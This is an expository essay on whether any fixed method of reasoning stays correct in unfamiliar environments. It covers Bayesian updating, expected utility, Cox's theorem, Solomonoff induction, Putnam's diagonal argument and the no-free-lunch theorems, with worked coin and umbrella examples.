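# Whether rational agents can have a complete account of reasoning that still works in unfamiliar environments

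## The standard framework of rational belief and choice, and how it can break down

Epistemology studies what an agent, whether a person, a firm or a machine, should believe, and decision theory studies what it should do when it is uncertain about the outcome. The standard framework, which became prominent around the middle of the twentieth century, covers both. A rational agent holds beliefs in degrees that obey the axioms of probability, and it updates them on new evidence by one fixed rule. It then picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the possible results are, weighted by how likely they are. The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds* describes a close relative, the "Standard Picture", on which rationality requires only consistency and coherence.

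Insurers and casinos use these rules to set prices, and statisticians run them on computers. In such settings, someone has usually worked out beforehand what could happen. The open question is whether these rules, or any other set someone could write down, stay correct when an agent faces conditions nobody designed them for, and how the agent could work out correct rules if they don't.

### Degrees of belief

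A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the axioms in a simple form. No credence may be negative. Credences across a full list of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to 1. The credence in any claim must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

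The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is about betting. Suppose an agent has credence 0.75 that A is true and 0.30 that A is false, which adds up to more than 1. It will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent has spent $105 to get $100. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Critics point out that a person who hates gambling may turn down a good bet without holding any odd beliefs. Some philosophers prefer an argument from accuracy, which says that for any credences that break the axioms, another set is closer to the truth whatever the truth turns out to be.

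The rule for changing credences is conditionalization. When an agent learns E, it replaces its old probability for each hypothesis H with its old probability for H given E. For example, an agent might think that a biased coin lands heads with chance either 0.6 or 0.4 on each flip, independently of the other flips, and give each hypothesis probability 0.5. Before the first flip there are four possibilities, since either hypothesis could be true and the coin could land heads or tails. The coin then lands heads.

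| Possibility | Before the flip | After seeing heads |
|---|---|---|
| chance 0.6, lands heads | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| chance 0.6, lands tails | 0.2 | 0 |
| chance 0.4, lands heads | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| chance 0.4, lands tails | 0.3 | 0 |

The agent drops the two tails possibilities to zero and scales up the other two by the same factor until they sum to 1. Its credence in the 0.6 hypothesis has gone from 0.5 to 0.6. A second head would take it to about 0.69, and a tail would bring it back to 0.5. Bayes' theorem puts the same step in one line:

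P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Scaling up multiplies each credence, so a hypothesis that starts with zero credence stays at zero, whatever the evidence.

### From belief to choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, staying dry with free hands has utility 10, and getting wet has utility 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent should take it. If the chance of rain were below one half, the agent should leave it at home, so a mistaken belief about the chance of rain can lead to the wrong choice.

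One family of arguments for maximizing expected utility starts from axioms about preference (for instance, that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and proves that anyone who satisfies them chooses as though maximizing expected utility. Another argument is that over many repeated gambles, the average gain per gamble is overwhelmingly likely to come close to the expected value. But the proof assumes that the gambles are independent. This is an assumption about the environment, and in medicine, for example, it often fails. A patient who stays sick after one course of antibiotics is more likely to stay sick after the next, because resistant bacteria spread.

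### What a complete account would have to do

A complete account of reasoning would be a statable set of rules that gives correct guidance in every environment, including guidance on when and how to apply the rules. That last requirement is demanding because an agent must list the acts, the states of the world and the outcomes before computing an expected utility. Neither conditionalization nor expected utility determines that list, and the choice of list can change how the acts compare. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) gives a textbook example in which a traveller knows nothing about the weather at her destination, so she treats every state as equally likely. If she lists rain and no rain, the probability of rain is 1/2. If she lists heavy rain, moderate rain and no rain, it is 2/3. With the umbrella utilities from above, both acts have an expected utility of 5 under the shorter list,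 but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of only about 3.3 under the longer one.

The word "guidance" is also ambiguous. A set of rules can be a standard, which determines which beliefs and choices are right, or a procedure, which an agent can carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Peano's axioms, which define the natural numbers, are the standard for correct addition, but they are no use as advice on how to teach a child to add. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, made the same distinction in ethics. He argued that critics who attack utilitarianism because it is hard to apply confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions.

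Many Bayesians, as philosophers call those who accept credences and conditionalization as norms, defend their rules as a description of how credences ought ideally to fit together. On this view, a person who falls short of the ideal is not evidence against it, just as a mistake in addition is not evidence against Peano's axioms of arithmetic. This seems right, but a standard that no agent can follow, and that comes with no advice on how to get closer to it, is little help to an agent whose usual methods have just stopped working.

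An environment is unfamiliar, in the sense used here, if it violates an assumption on which a rule's past success depended, however new or familiar it otherwise looks. A driver who takes the ferry from France to England finds roads, cars and signs much like the ones at home, but her habit of keeping right, which has kept her safe for years, is now dangerous.

### Hume's problem

In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume gave the classic reason for doubting that any rule of this kind is guaranteed to work. We expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us because bread has done so before. This inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and Hume asked what could justify this uniformity principle. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* presents Hume's argument as a dilemma. Pure reasoning cannot establish the principle, because nature could change its course without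 contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from experience to the future already assumes it. Hume concluded that custom, not reason, leads us to expect the future to resemble the past, but he did not want people to stop expecting it.

Conditionalization does not avoid this problem. Suppose an agent has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Whether it should now be more confident that the next one will be black depends on its prior, the credences it held before the observations, and some priors satisfy every axiom yet make it less confident. Such priors can be reasonable. Someone drawing cards from a shuffled pack should expect black a little less after each black card, because she knows the pack holds only twenty-six. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that satisfies the coherence norms. Objective Bayesians add further constraints, such as spreading credence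 evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise, but then they face the problem of the traveller and her two lists.

### Three ways for a rule to fail

Hume's worry applies to every inductive rule. A particular rule can also fail because it yields no answer, because the agent cannot carry it out, or because one of its assumptions is false.

Conditionalization yields no answer when the agent had zero credence in what it has just learned, since the formula then divides by zero. New theories are a more common source of trouble. The philosopher of science John Earman imagined a physics student whose first piece of information about general relativity is that it entails a long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. She rightly lowers her credence in Newton's theory, but conditionalization can't account for the change because she never had an earlier, lower credence in that piece of information. The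 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology describes two repairs. One restricts the rule to evidence that the agent already had a plan for, which removes the counterexample but doesn't specify how the student should update. The other adds the new theory while keeping the ratios between credences in the old ones. If the credences in two old theories were in the ratio 1 to 2, the credences in all three are now in the ratio 1 to 2 to x, and the credence in the first, among the theories under consideration, falls from 1/3 to 1/(3 + x). This explains why the drop is reasonable, but the rule does not fix the value of x.

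Expected utility also has gaps. In the Pasadena game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and wins or loses an amount that depends on the number of tosses. The expected value would be the sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, which comes to about 0.69 in that order, but rearranging the terms can make it equal any other number. The game therefore has no well-defined expected utility. The student's case is harder to dismiss than this game, because scientists do think of new theories, while no casino could cover the game's larger prizes.

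Nobody can fully follow the axioms, which require credence 1 in every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. Leonard Savage, who gave expected-utility theory one of its best-known sets of axioms, noted that an agent who has to bet on a remote digit of pi would need to compute the digit to comply fully, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, but suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox. An agent would also never finish writing down a separate credence for each possible sequence of a hundred coin flips, because there are about 10^30 of them. A Bayesian can reply that these are problems with using the axioms as a procedure, and that the axioms are still the right standard for judging beliefs and choices.

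Agents can often notice when the formula has no value or the computation doesn't end. But when an assumption is false, everything may appear to run normally.

### The coin that alternates

Go back to the agent with the odd coin, and suppose that a hidden mechanism makes it land heads, tails, heads, tails, without exception. Each head multiplies the agent's odds on the 0.6 hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Only the surplus of heads over tails makes any difference:

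odds on 0.6 against 0.4 = 1.5^(heads − tails)

After 50 heads and 50 tails, the exponent is zero and the odds are even, as they were at the start. The agent's probability for heads on flip 101 is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and another million flips wouldn't improve its predictions. Yet anyone who glanced at the record would predict heads on flip 101.

In between, the agent does slightly worse than that. After each head its credence in the 0.6 hypothesis rises to 0.6, so its probability for another head is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but the next flip is always tails. Suppose that after every head someone offers it a ticket that costs 51 cents and pays $1 on another head. If the agent values each dollar equally, it will buy every ticket, expecting to gain a cent each time. Over the hundred flips it buys fifty losing tickets and loses $25.50. This is not a Dutch book, because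 the agent's credences satisfy every axiom and the same purchases would have made money on some other coin. The losses come from a mismatch between the agent and this coin, which the axioms were never meant to rule out.

The agent's arithmetic is correct, but its hypothesis space, the set of possibilities to which it assigns nonzero probability, is too narrow. Both of its hypotheses treat the flips as independent, so it gives zero probability to the hypothesis that the coin always alternates, and conditionalization cannot raise a probability of zero. On either of its hypotheses, the exact sequence of thirty alternating flips has a probability of about 5 in ten billion. If the agent had initially given strict alternation beginning with heads a probability of even one in a billion, that hypothesis would have become more probable than the other two combined by the thirtieth flip.

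Even if the agent had included alternation, it would have failed in the same way on a source that repeats heads, heads, tails, and somebody would have had to add that pattern too. Statisticians have methods for detecting a failed model, but a person usually has to decide to run them.

Philosophers, mathematicians and others have responded to this problem in different ways. Some hold that one prior can cover all cases. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which spreads probability over all computable environments and gives more to those with shorter programs. Mathematicians have proved that every fixed method, however broad, fails in some environment. Some philosophers of science hold that particular facts about each subject, rather than universal rules, justify inductive inferences. Some researchers who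 study bounded rationality hold that a rule is rational only for the environments it fits. The writer David Chapman thinks that no method is ever enough, and uses the term meta-rationality for the skill of choosing, combining, repairing and creating formal methods to suit a situation. Another proposal is regeneration, in which an agent rederives a rule from deeper principles so that it can change the rule when conditions change. Others regard philosophical reasoning as a general method for questions that nobody has faced before.

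## The case that one set of rules holds in every environment

In *Towards an Informational Pragmatic Realism*, the physicist Ariel Caticha (2014) argues that rules of reasoning must be general, because narrower rules would fail people when they knew little about a problem, which is when they would need rules most. He starts from the difficulty that a person has to know enough about a problem to pick a method built for it. For example, a doctor who recognises malaria can follow the treatment protocol for it, but has no protocol to look up for an unknown fever. On Caticha's view, two people who know different things may believe different things, but they must reason by the same rules.

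This explains why anyone would want a universal method, but it doesn't show that one exists. People who think one does (universalists) therefore try to derive it from premises that hardly anyone would reject.

### Cox's theorem

In 1946 Richard Cox published a theorem that derives the rules of probability without any mention of bets or frequencies. Caticha's version of the argument has three main premises:

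- A degree of belief is a single real number.
- The agent's beliefs in "A or B" and in "A and B" depend in some fixed way on its beliefs in A and in B, including its belief in each given the other. The dependence is the same for every subject matter.
- If the agent can work out a degree of belief by two routes, both routes must give the same answer.

Suppose that three horses run in a race that only one can win, and the agent wants its degree of belief that one of the three will win. It can combine the first two horses and then bring in the third, or combine the last two and then bring in the first. If F is the combining function and x, y and z are the three degrees of belief, consistency requires:

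F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Averaging fails this test. With beliefs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, combining the first two first gives 0.275, while combining the last two first gives 0.2. Addition passes, giving 0.7 both ways. Some other functions also pass, but every well-behaved function that passes for all values is addition on a relabelled scale. Caticha compares this to temperature. Any scale that ranks hotter things above colder ones would do, but physicists prefer Kelvin because it makes their equations simpler.

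The rule for "and" comes from a similar argument. "A and (B or C)" means the same as "(A and B) or (A and C)", so the agent must reach the same degree of belief for both, and this leads to the product rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Bayes' theorem follows from the product rule in one line, but the argument so far covers only how beliefs fit together at a single time. Caticha argues separately for a rule for changing beliefs: the agent should adopt the probabilities that differ least from its old ones while fitting the new information. Conditionalization is a special case of that rule.

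The computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a gap in Cox's argument. If there are only finitely many claims to have beliefs about, only finitely many values of x, y and z come up, and F has to pass the test only for those values. Halpern built a consistent system of beliefs for this finite case, and it isn't equivalent to probability theory. Caticha (2009), in *Quantifying Rational Belief*, accepts Halpern's mathematics but replies that a rule meant for all agents and all subjects has to work for all values, because people with different information will hold different degrees of belief.

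The reply works, but it assumes universality. Cox's theorem shows that if one quantitative rule covers every subject, that rule is probability theory. Someone who doubts that any rule covers every subject, as the philosopher of science John Norton does, can accept the whole proof without giving up that doubt. Unlike some universalists, Caticha regards his criteria of rationality as provisional and expects better science to lead to better ones.

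### Sure losses and dominated strategies

The Dutch book argument, which reaches the same axioms through betting, assumes that the agent will buy or sell any bet at the price its credences make fair, whoever proposes the bet and whatever other bets it already holds. A broader family of arguments does without the bookmaker. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well however the world turns out, and better in at least one case. A traveller choosing whether to take an umbrella might also own a broken one, which leaves her wet if it rains and encumbered if it doesn't:

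| Act | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the good umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Take no umbrella | 0 | 10 |
| Take the broken umbrella | 0 | 5 |

She should never take the broken umbrella, because going without an umbrella is just as good in the rain and better when it is dry. The other two acts are defensible, since the better one depends on whether the chance of rain is above or below one half.

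Statisticians have proved that, under fairly broad conditions, every strategy that no other strategy dominates maximizes expected utility for some prior, or is a limit of strategies that do. These general results are called complete class theorems. The agent only has to want to avoid being worse off for no reason, and it is hard to think of an environment where wanting that would be a mistake.

The argument's weak point is that it requires only "some prior". A woman who carries an umbrella across the Atacama Desert every day isn't choosing a dominated strategy, because carrying one is the right choice for someone who thinks rain is likely. Universal rules can help her only if they also cover which priors to start from. Solomonoff induction is the most ambitious attempt to provide such rules.

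### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's method, published in 1964, treats every problem of learning from experience as predicting the next item in a sequence. An agent can write any record of observations as a string of bits, for example with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and then predict the next bit.

Each hypothesis is a computer program, a string of bits that makes a fixed reference computer print a sequence. A program that prints 101010 without end is the hypothesis that the coin alternates. Because the method includes every program, it includes every pattern a computer could generate, so nobody has to think of alternation beforehand.

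Each program gets a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits. Rathmanner and Hutter derive this weighting by treating all strings of the same length as equally likely. Among 20-bit strings, for example, a 10-bit program begins 1,024, because the remaining ten bits can be anything. A 12-bit program begins only 256, so it gets a quarter of the weight. The weight 2^−L is also the chance of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit. Short programs get much more weight than long ones, but every program gets a weight above zero.

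To make a prediction, the agent first discards every program whose output disagrees with what the agent has seen. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the total weight of the surviving programs that print 1 next, divided by the total weight of the survivors that print either 0 or 1 next. Suppose for simplicity that only three programs have survived, with lengths of 10, 12 and 15 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 32 to 8 to 1. If the 10-bit and 15-bit programs print 1 next and the 12-bit program prints 0, the probability of a 1 is 33/41, or about 0.8. If the next bit turns out to be 0, the agent discards the 10-bit and 15-bit programs and relies on the 12-bit program.

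This is ordinary conditionalization with a specified prior, except that in the real method infinitely many programs remain at every stage. It also handles random sources such as a biased coin, because a weighted mixture of deterministic programs can produce any probabilities a computer can calculate.

If the shortest program for alternation is 30 bits long, its weight is about one in a billion. That starting credence would have kept the agent with only two hypotheses about the alternating coin from failing. The repeating pattern heads, heads, tails has a short program too.

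Rathmanner and Hutter think the universal prior also solves the problem of new theories. The physics student who has just heard of general relativity needs a starting credence for it. Rathmanner and Hutter would give the theory the weight 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes its predictions, and then update on all the old evidence as though the theory had been considered from the beginning. A theory rigged to fit the data by listing them needs a program about as long as the data, so it starts with a tiny weight. They compare this to the ancient astronomers who kept the Earth at the centre of the universe by adding epicycles (small circles upon the planets' circular paths), each of which made their theory more complicated.

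### The error bound

The strongest argument for Solomonoff's method is that it limits how many mistakes an agent can make. Suppose that a 100-bit program generates the sequence. That program starts with a weight of 2^−100 and keeps it forever, because it never gets a bit wrong. All the programs together start with a total weight of at most 1. An agent that always bets on the likelier bit makes a mistake only when at least half of the remaining weight is on programs that predict the wrong bit. The agent then drops those programs, so each mistake cuts the total weight at least in half. Since the total can't fall below the true program's weight, the agent makes at most 100 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives the general result that the method makes only finitely many errors on any computable sequence.

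When the source is random, nobody can avoid errors, so the fair comparison is between the agent's probability for the next bit and the true probability. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected total of the squared differences is finite. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the bound for binary sequences, where k is the length in bits of a program that computes the true probabilities:

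expected sum of (true probability of 0 − agent's probability of 0)² ≤ k × ln √2 + constant

The logarithmic factor is about 0.347, so for an environment with a 100-bit description the total is at most about 35, plus the constant, however long the sequence is. A difference of 0.1 between the two probabilities adds 0.01 to the total, so, leaving the constant aside, the agent can expect to be off by that much on at most about 3,500 flips, even in a record of a billion.

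The proof resembles the argument about halving. The mixture assigns every sequence at least 2^−100 times the probability that the true source assigns it, up to a constant factor. This limits the expected total divergence between the two sets of predictions, measured by relative entropy, to 100 × ln 2, or about 69. The squared difference at each step is at most half the divergence, so the expected total squared difference is at most about 35.

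Hutter also compares the method with an agent that knows the true probabilities from the start. Both agents guess each bit at random, in proportion to the probabilities they assign. If the informed agent makes a million errors on average in a 100-bit environment, Solomonoff's method will make at most about 11,800 more, or 1.2 percent, again leaving the constant aside.

The bound covers sudden changes. For example, a coin might alternate for 734,912 flips and then land heads every time. A program that produces this sequence has to specify when the change happens, which takes about 20 bits, and what happens afterwards, which takes a few more. The limit on the agent's mistakes rises by a few dozen at most. Rathmanner and Hutter stress that they don't assume that the future will resemble the past. A surprising change makes the environment more complex, which weakens the guarantee by a definite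 amount that no other position specifies as exactly.

Even when the total error is bounded, the errors can still do too much harm. A total squared error of 35 allows 35 predictions that are completely confident and completely wrong, and the bound doesn't determine when they will occur. A driver who comes off a ferry and keeps to the wrong side of the road may be killed by the first such error.

The bound also depends on the complexity of the whole environment, including the parts that the agent doesn't care about. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but the films are part of the sequence, and any realistic source of films is very complex. They proved that when a simple pattern fixes some of the bits in a complicated sequence, the total error on those bits can grow without limit, though very slowly. The sum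 of the squared errors stays finite, but their bound on it more than quadruples with each bit in the pattern's description, and they don't know whether it can be improved much. For rules that sort items into two classes and run within a fixed time limit, they proved a much smaller bound, which grows only a little faster than the cube of the rule's length. An agent can therefore count on learning a simple rule in a complicated environment, but the figure of 35 doesn't apply in that case.

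### A law and not a tool

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because no program can calculate the weights, so users have to approximate it. Universalists don't see this as a refutation. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Beautiful Probability*, contrasts statisticians who collect tools for particular problems with Bayesians like himself, who look for laws. He argues that probability theory still applies to people who can't do the full calculation, just as the laws of physics still apply to a Boeing 747 even though engineers can't calculate the airflow around it atom by atom.

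Yudkowsky's later essay *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* makes the point with mazes. In a maze on flat ground, the shortest path from A to C is never longer than any path from A to C through B. This is true even if walkers have no way to find the shortest path. *Law-Thinking*, a page on the rationality forum LessWrong, treats Solomonoff induction as an optimum of this kind that nobody can use directly. A person can use Bayes' theorem as one tool among many without judging every other method by it.

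On this view, when an agent's reasoning fails in a new setting, the fault lies in how it approximates the universal prior. The agent with two hypotheses about the alternating coin approximated the prior poorly, and the prior itself would have worked. Rathmanner and Hutter go further and suggest that any useful method a computer can run approximates Solomonoff's in some way.

The defence is a good answer to the claim that a failed statistical model refutes probability theory. But engineers can test a model of the wing in a wind tunnel, and they know roughly at what speeds their simplified equations stop being accurate. An agent in an unfamiliar environment can't compare its approximation with the exact calculation, and the law doesn't rank approximations.

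Context tree weighting, one of the practical methods that Rathmanner and Hutter list, considers only sources whose next bit depends on a limited number of the bits just before it. It would learn that a coin alternates or that it repeats heads, heads, tails, but it would never learn the sequence of every 74th binary digit of pi, which Rathmanner and Hutter give as an example of a pattern that the exact method would eventually predict. The error bound applies to the exact method, and an agent can't assume that it also applies to the method it actually runs.

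### Coherence does not select a prior

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI safety researcher Jesse Clifton and a co-author agree that nobody should choose a dominated strategy, but they think this settles very little. An agent that avoids such strategies behaves as if it had some prior and some utility function, but that doesn't mean it must write down probabilities and calculate with them, or that it should have any particular prior. A prior fitted to its choices afterwards may have nothing to do with what it believes.

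They point out that an agent can avoid sure losses without having precise credences. Suppose the traveller will say only that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7. Taking the good umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and taking none has an expected utility between 3 and 7, so neither act is better across the whole range. She can still avoid sure loss by following Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule for agents with imprecise credences. The rule determines which whole plans are permissible, and she picks one of them. She can use a further principle to pick, such as choosing the plan whose expected utility is highest in the worst case, which here means taking the umbrella.

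A universalist can reply that the universal prior fills this gap. But this adds a premise, that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence, and Clifton and his co-author argue that no appeal to good performance can support it. Even if simple theories have done well so far, the hypothesis that they will stop doing well tomorrow fits the record just as well as the hypothesis that they will continue, and it seems less likely mainly because it is more complicated. They think people must accept or reject such a principle based on how compelling they find it on reflection.

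Rathmanner and Hutter treat strings of bits even-handedly, but they also have to choose a computer to run them. The weights depend on that choice, much as the traveller's probability of rain depended on whether she listed two kinds of weather or three. The universalist is still in a better position than the traveller, because a translation program of fixed length lets programs written for one computer run on another. Two universal priors can therefore differ only by a constant factor, and enough data will bring their predictions together. If the translation takes 1,000 bits, though, the error bound rises by about 350. When an agent has just arrived somewhere strange and has to act on a handful of observations, its choice of programming language may affect its predictions more than anything it has seen.

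Clifton and his co-author have a similar worry about long-run guarantees. These assume that the agent finds out how its choices turned out and can try again after a mistake, but agents never observe some outcomes, and some mistakes are permanent. A good track record has limits too. Gut feeling may be reliable for judging other people's characters but useless for picking stocks, and a person can tell where to trust it only if she has some idea of why it works. If her only support for that idea is the track record of the method she used to form it, she faces the same question about where that method is reliable.

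### Whether a belief must be a single number

In *The Credence Assumption*, the machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani disputes the first premise of Cox's theorem, that each belief is represented by a single real number. Masrani argues that the theorem doesn't apply to anyone who declines to make this assumption, whereas nobody can opt out of a law of physics such as the limit on travelling faster than light. Masrani cites Kevin Van Horn, who wrote a guide to the theorem and noted that the premise makes any two claims comparable, so that either one is more plausible than the other or they are exactly equal in plausibility.

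Caticha had already answered an objection of this kind from Norton. Caticha grants that one number can't capture people's attitudes to a claim, since they may find it plausible, desirable or relevant to different degrees. But his premise concerns only the intensity of belief, and he calls it close to a tautology because an intensity, by definition, can only be greater or smaller.

That doesn't settle whether every belief has such an intensity. Someone might be unable to say whether a permanent settlement on Mars by 2200 is more or less likely than drawing a red card from a shuffled pack. If she thought the two were equally likely, making one slightly more likely would break the tie. Yet if she compared the settlement with drawing either a red card or the ace of spades, which is clearly slightly more likely than drawing a red card, she would probably be just as unable to decide. She could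 force herself to name a number, and sometimes that is useful, but she wouldn't be reporting a belief she already had.

Masrani overstates his case when he claims that Dutch book arguments also disappear once someone rejects the premise. In his own example, a person pays 90 cents each for two tickets, only one of which can pay out a dollar. She loses money whether or not she puts numbers on her uncertainty. She would lose nothing by refusing both tickets, so the argument restricts what she should buy but not how she should represent her uncertainty.

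For important decisions, Masrani prefers an approach from critical rationalism, the philosophy of Karl Popper. People think up courses of action, criticize them as much as they can, and keep those that survive. He puts particular weight on inventing new options, whereas expected-utility theory takes the options as given. A universalist can answer that somebody who invents a new option must still choose between it and the old one, and that dominance applies to this choice like any other. But if each option would do better in some circumstances, each is the best choice under some prior, and dominance doesn't settle the choice.

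## Proofs that every fixed method fails somewhere

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and no method that runs on a computer can learn every computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed why in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to define exactly how strongly any body of evidence supports any hypothesis. Putnam treated such a definition as a design for a learning machine, and he proved that every such machine misses some pattern that another machine could find.

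### Putnam's diagonal argument

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, reduces the argument to two conditions. A universal predictor should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. No predictor can meet both, because anyone can use a computable predictor to build a sequence that defeats it. At each step, they run the predictor on the sequence so far and choose as the next outcome the one to which it gives the lower probability. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gives the actual next outcome a probability above 0.5.

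Suppose a predictor estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2), a formula that goes back to Laplace. If the builder chooses heads whenever there is a tie, the first five steps are:

| Flip | Record so far | Predicted chance of heads | Outcome the builder chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | heads |
| 2 | H | 2/3 | tails |
| 3 | HT | 1/2 | heads |
| 4 | HTH | 3/5 | tails |
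| 5 | HTHT | 1/2 | heads |

The result is the alternating coin. Adding the missed pattern to the predictor changes which sequence defeats it, but some sequence always will. Suppose the agent gives half its starting credence to strict alternation beginning with heads, and the other half to Laplace's formula. Its probability for heads on the first flip is now 0.75, so the builder chooses tails. That rules out the added pattern, leaving only Laplace's formula, and the sequence continues heads, heads, tails, heads, tails.

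The failure is severe when measured by log loss, a common score for forecasts that equals the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. In base 2, a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of one bit, and a forecast that gives the actual outcome probability 1 has a loss of zero. A predictor loses at least one bit on every flip of the sequence built against it, while a program that generates the sequence loses nothing.

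Universalists can't dismiss these sequences as absurdly complicated either. A program that generates one needs only the predictor's code and a few extra lines, so a simple predictor fails on a simple sequence. Running the program does require enough computing power to run the predictor at every step. There is no reason to think that coins or the weather behave like this, but an opponent might. For example, a fraudster with a copy of a bank's detection software could test each planned payment on it and send only the ones that pass.

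Putnam's argument doesn't show that any single sequence defeats every predictor. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) reports the philosopher Gordon Belot's result that, under several definitions of success, for each computable method there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in further cases too. People can therefore keep improving their methods for ever without reaching a best one. Belot also shows that each method has an "evil twin", which succeeds only where the first method fails.

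### How Solomonoff's predictor escapes

Solomonoff's predictor meets the first of Putnam's conditions but fails the second. Its simplest version is a weighted mixture of all computable sources. Sterkenburg shows that on any sequence, even one that no program could generate, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a fixed amount. If that computable predictor has a weight of 2^−100 in the mixture, the excess is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is.

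The builder can't defeat this mixture, because nobody can compute which outcome it gives the lower probability, but for the same reason nobody can use it to make predictions. Sterkenburg points out that the mixture was compared with computable predictors because those are the only ones people can use, and by that standard the mixture itself isn't a possible method.

The mathematician Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's ideas rigorous, widened the class to include programs that may stop printing partway through. With this wider class, a computer can approximate the weight of a sequence using estimates that only rise towards the true value, and the class contains a universal member. But a prediction is one weight divided by another, so its estimate can go up or down as the estimates of the two weights rise.

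Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, worked out how uncomputable the different versions of Solomonoff's prior are. Sterkenburg credits them with the first proof that a computer can't approximate the prior's predictions from below, and gives a shorter one. If a computer could, a program could extend a run of heads until the estimated probability of another head passed 0.5, insert a tail, and repeat. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would never settle on the right predictions for it, which contradicts the guarantee that it learns every computable sequence.

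A computer can still produce estimates that eventually settle on the right prediction, but its user can't tell how close the current estimate is, and at some point she has to stop and use it. If a program decides when to stop, that program and the estimates together make a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies. If no program could make that decision, a machine can't carry out her whole method. A more powerful computer wouldn't help, since the builder could use one too.

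Universalists reply that the exact method is a standard for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg objects that this standard gives almost no guidance, because any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's under some choice of reference computer and time limit. If so, Rathmanner and Hutter are right to suggest that every useful method approximates the universal one, but useless methods do too. Universalists could rule out reference computers chosen this way as unnatural, though they would need an argument from outside the theory. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to study what each practical method assumes and which data those assumptions suit.

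### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published results that seem even more discouraging. They found that, averaged over all possible situations, no method is better than any other. An example with three coin flips shows why. There are eight possible sequences and 128 predictors that make a definite guess before each flip. The table gives the number of correct guesses for three of them. The second and third predictors both guess heads on the first flip.

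| Sequence | Always heads | Same as the last flip | Opposite of the last flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| HTH | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| HTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| THH | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| TTH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TTT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The other 125 predictors also score 12. Whatever the agent has seen so far, half of the sequences that match it continue with heads and half with tails, so any guess is right in exactly half of them. Every predictor also has the same spread of scores: one perfect score, one zero, three twos and three ones.

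The same happens when the task is to sort things into classes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone learning to predict which bowls of porridge are tasty from their temperature, colour and smell. If each feature has two values, there are eight kinds of bowl. After the learner has tasted six, there are four possibilities for the last two. Any pair of guesses is right about both bowls in one case, about one bowl in two cases, and about neither in the fourth.

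Researchers often choose between models by cross-validation, testing each model on data held back from its training and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert argued that, without assumptions about the world, this is no better justified than keeping the model that does worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies the same reasoning to two scientists who form their hypotheses by different fixed procedures. Without assumptions about the world, the theorems give no reason to prefer either scientist's hypothesis.

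All of this depends on giving the eight sequences equal weight, which amounts to certainty that the flips are independent and fair. If ravens could only be black or white, an agent who weighted all sequences of raven colours equally would see a hundred black ravens and still think the next one was as likely to be white as black. Nobody can learn anything under that assumption, so every method of learning does equally badly.

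The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, calls people who adopt this prior "strongly biased". It gives probability 1 to the set of infinite sequences that no program could generate and in which heads come up half the time in the long run, so anyone who starts with it has ruled out nearly everything that induction could discover.

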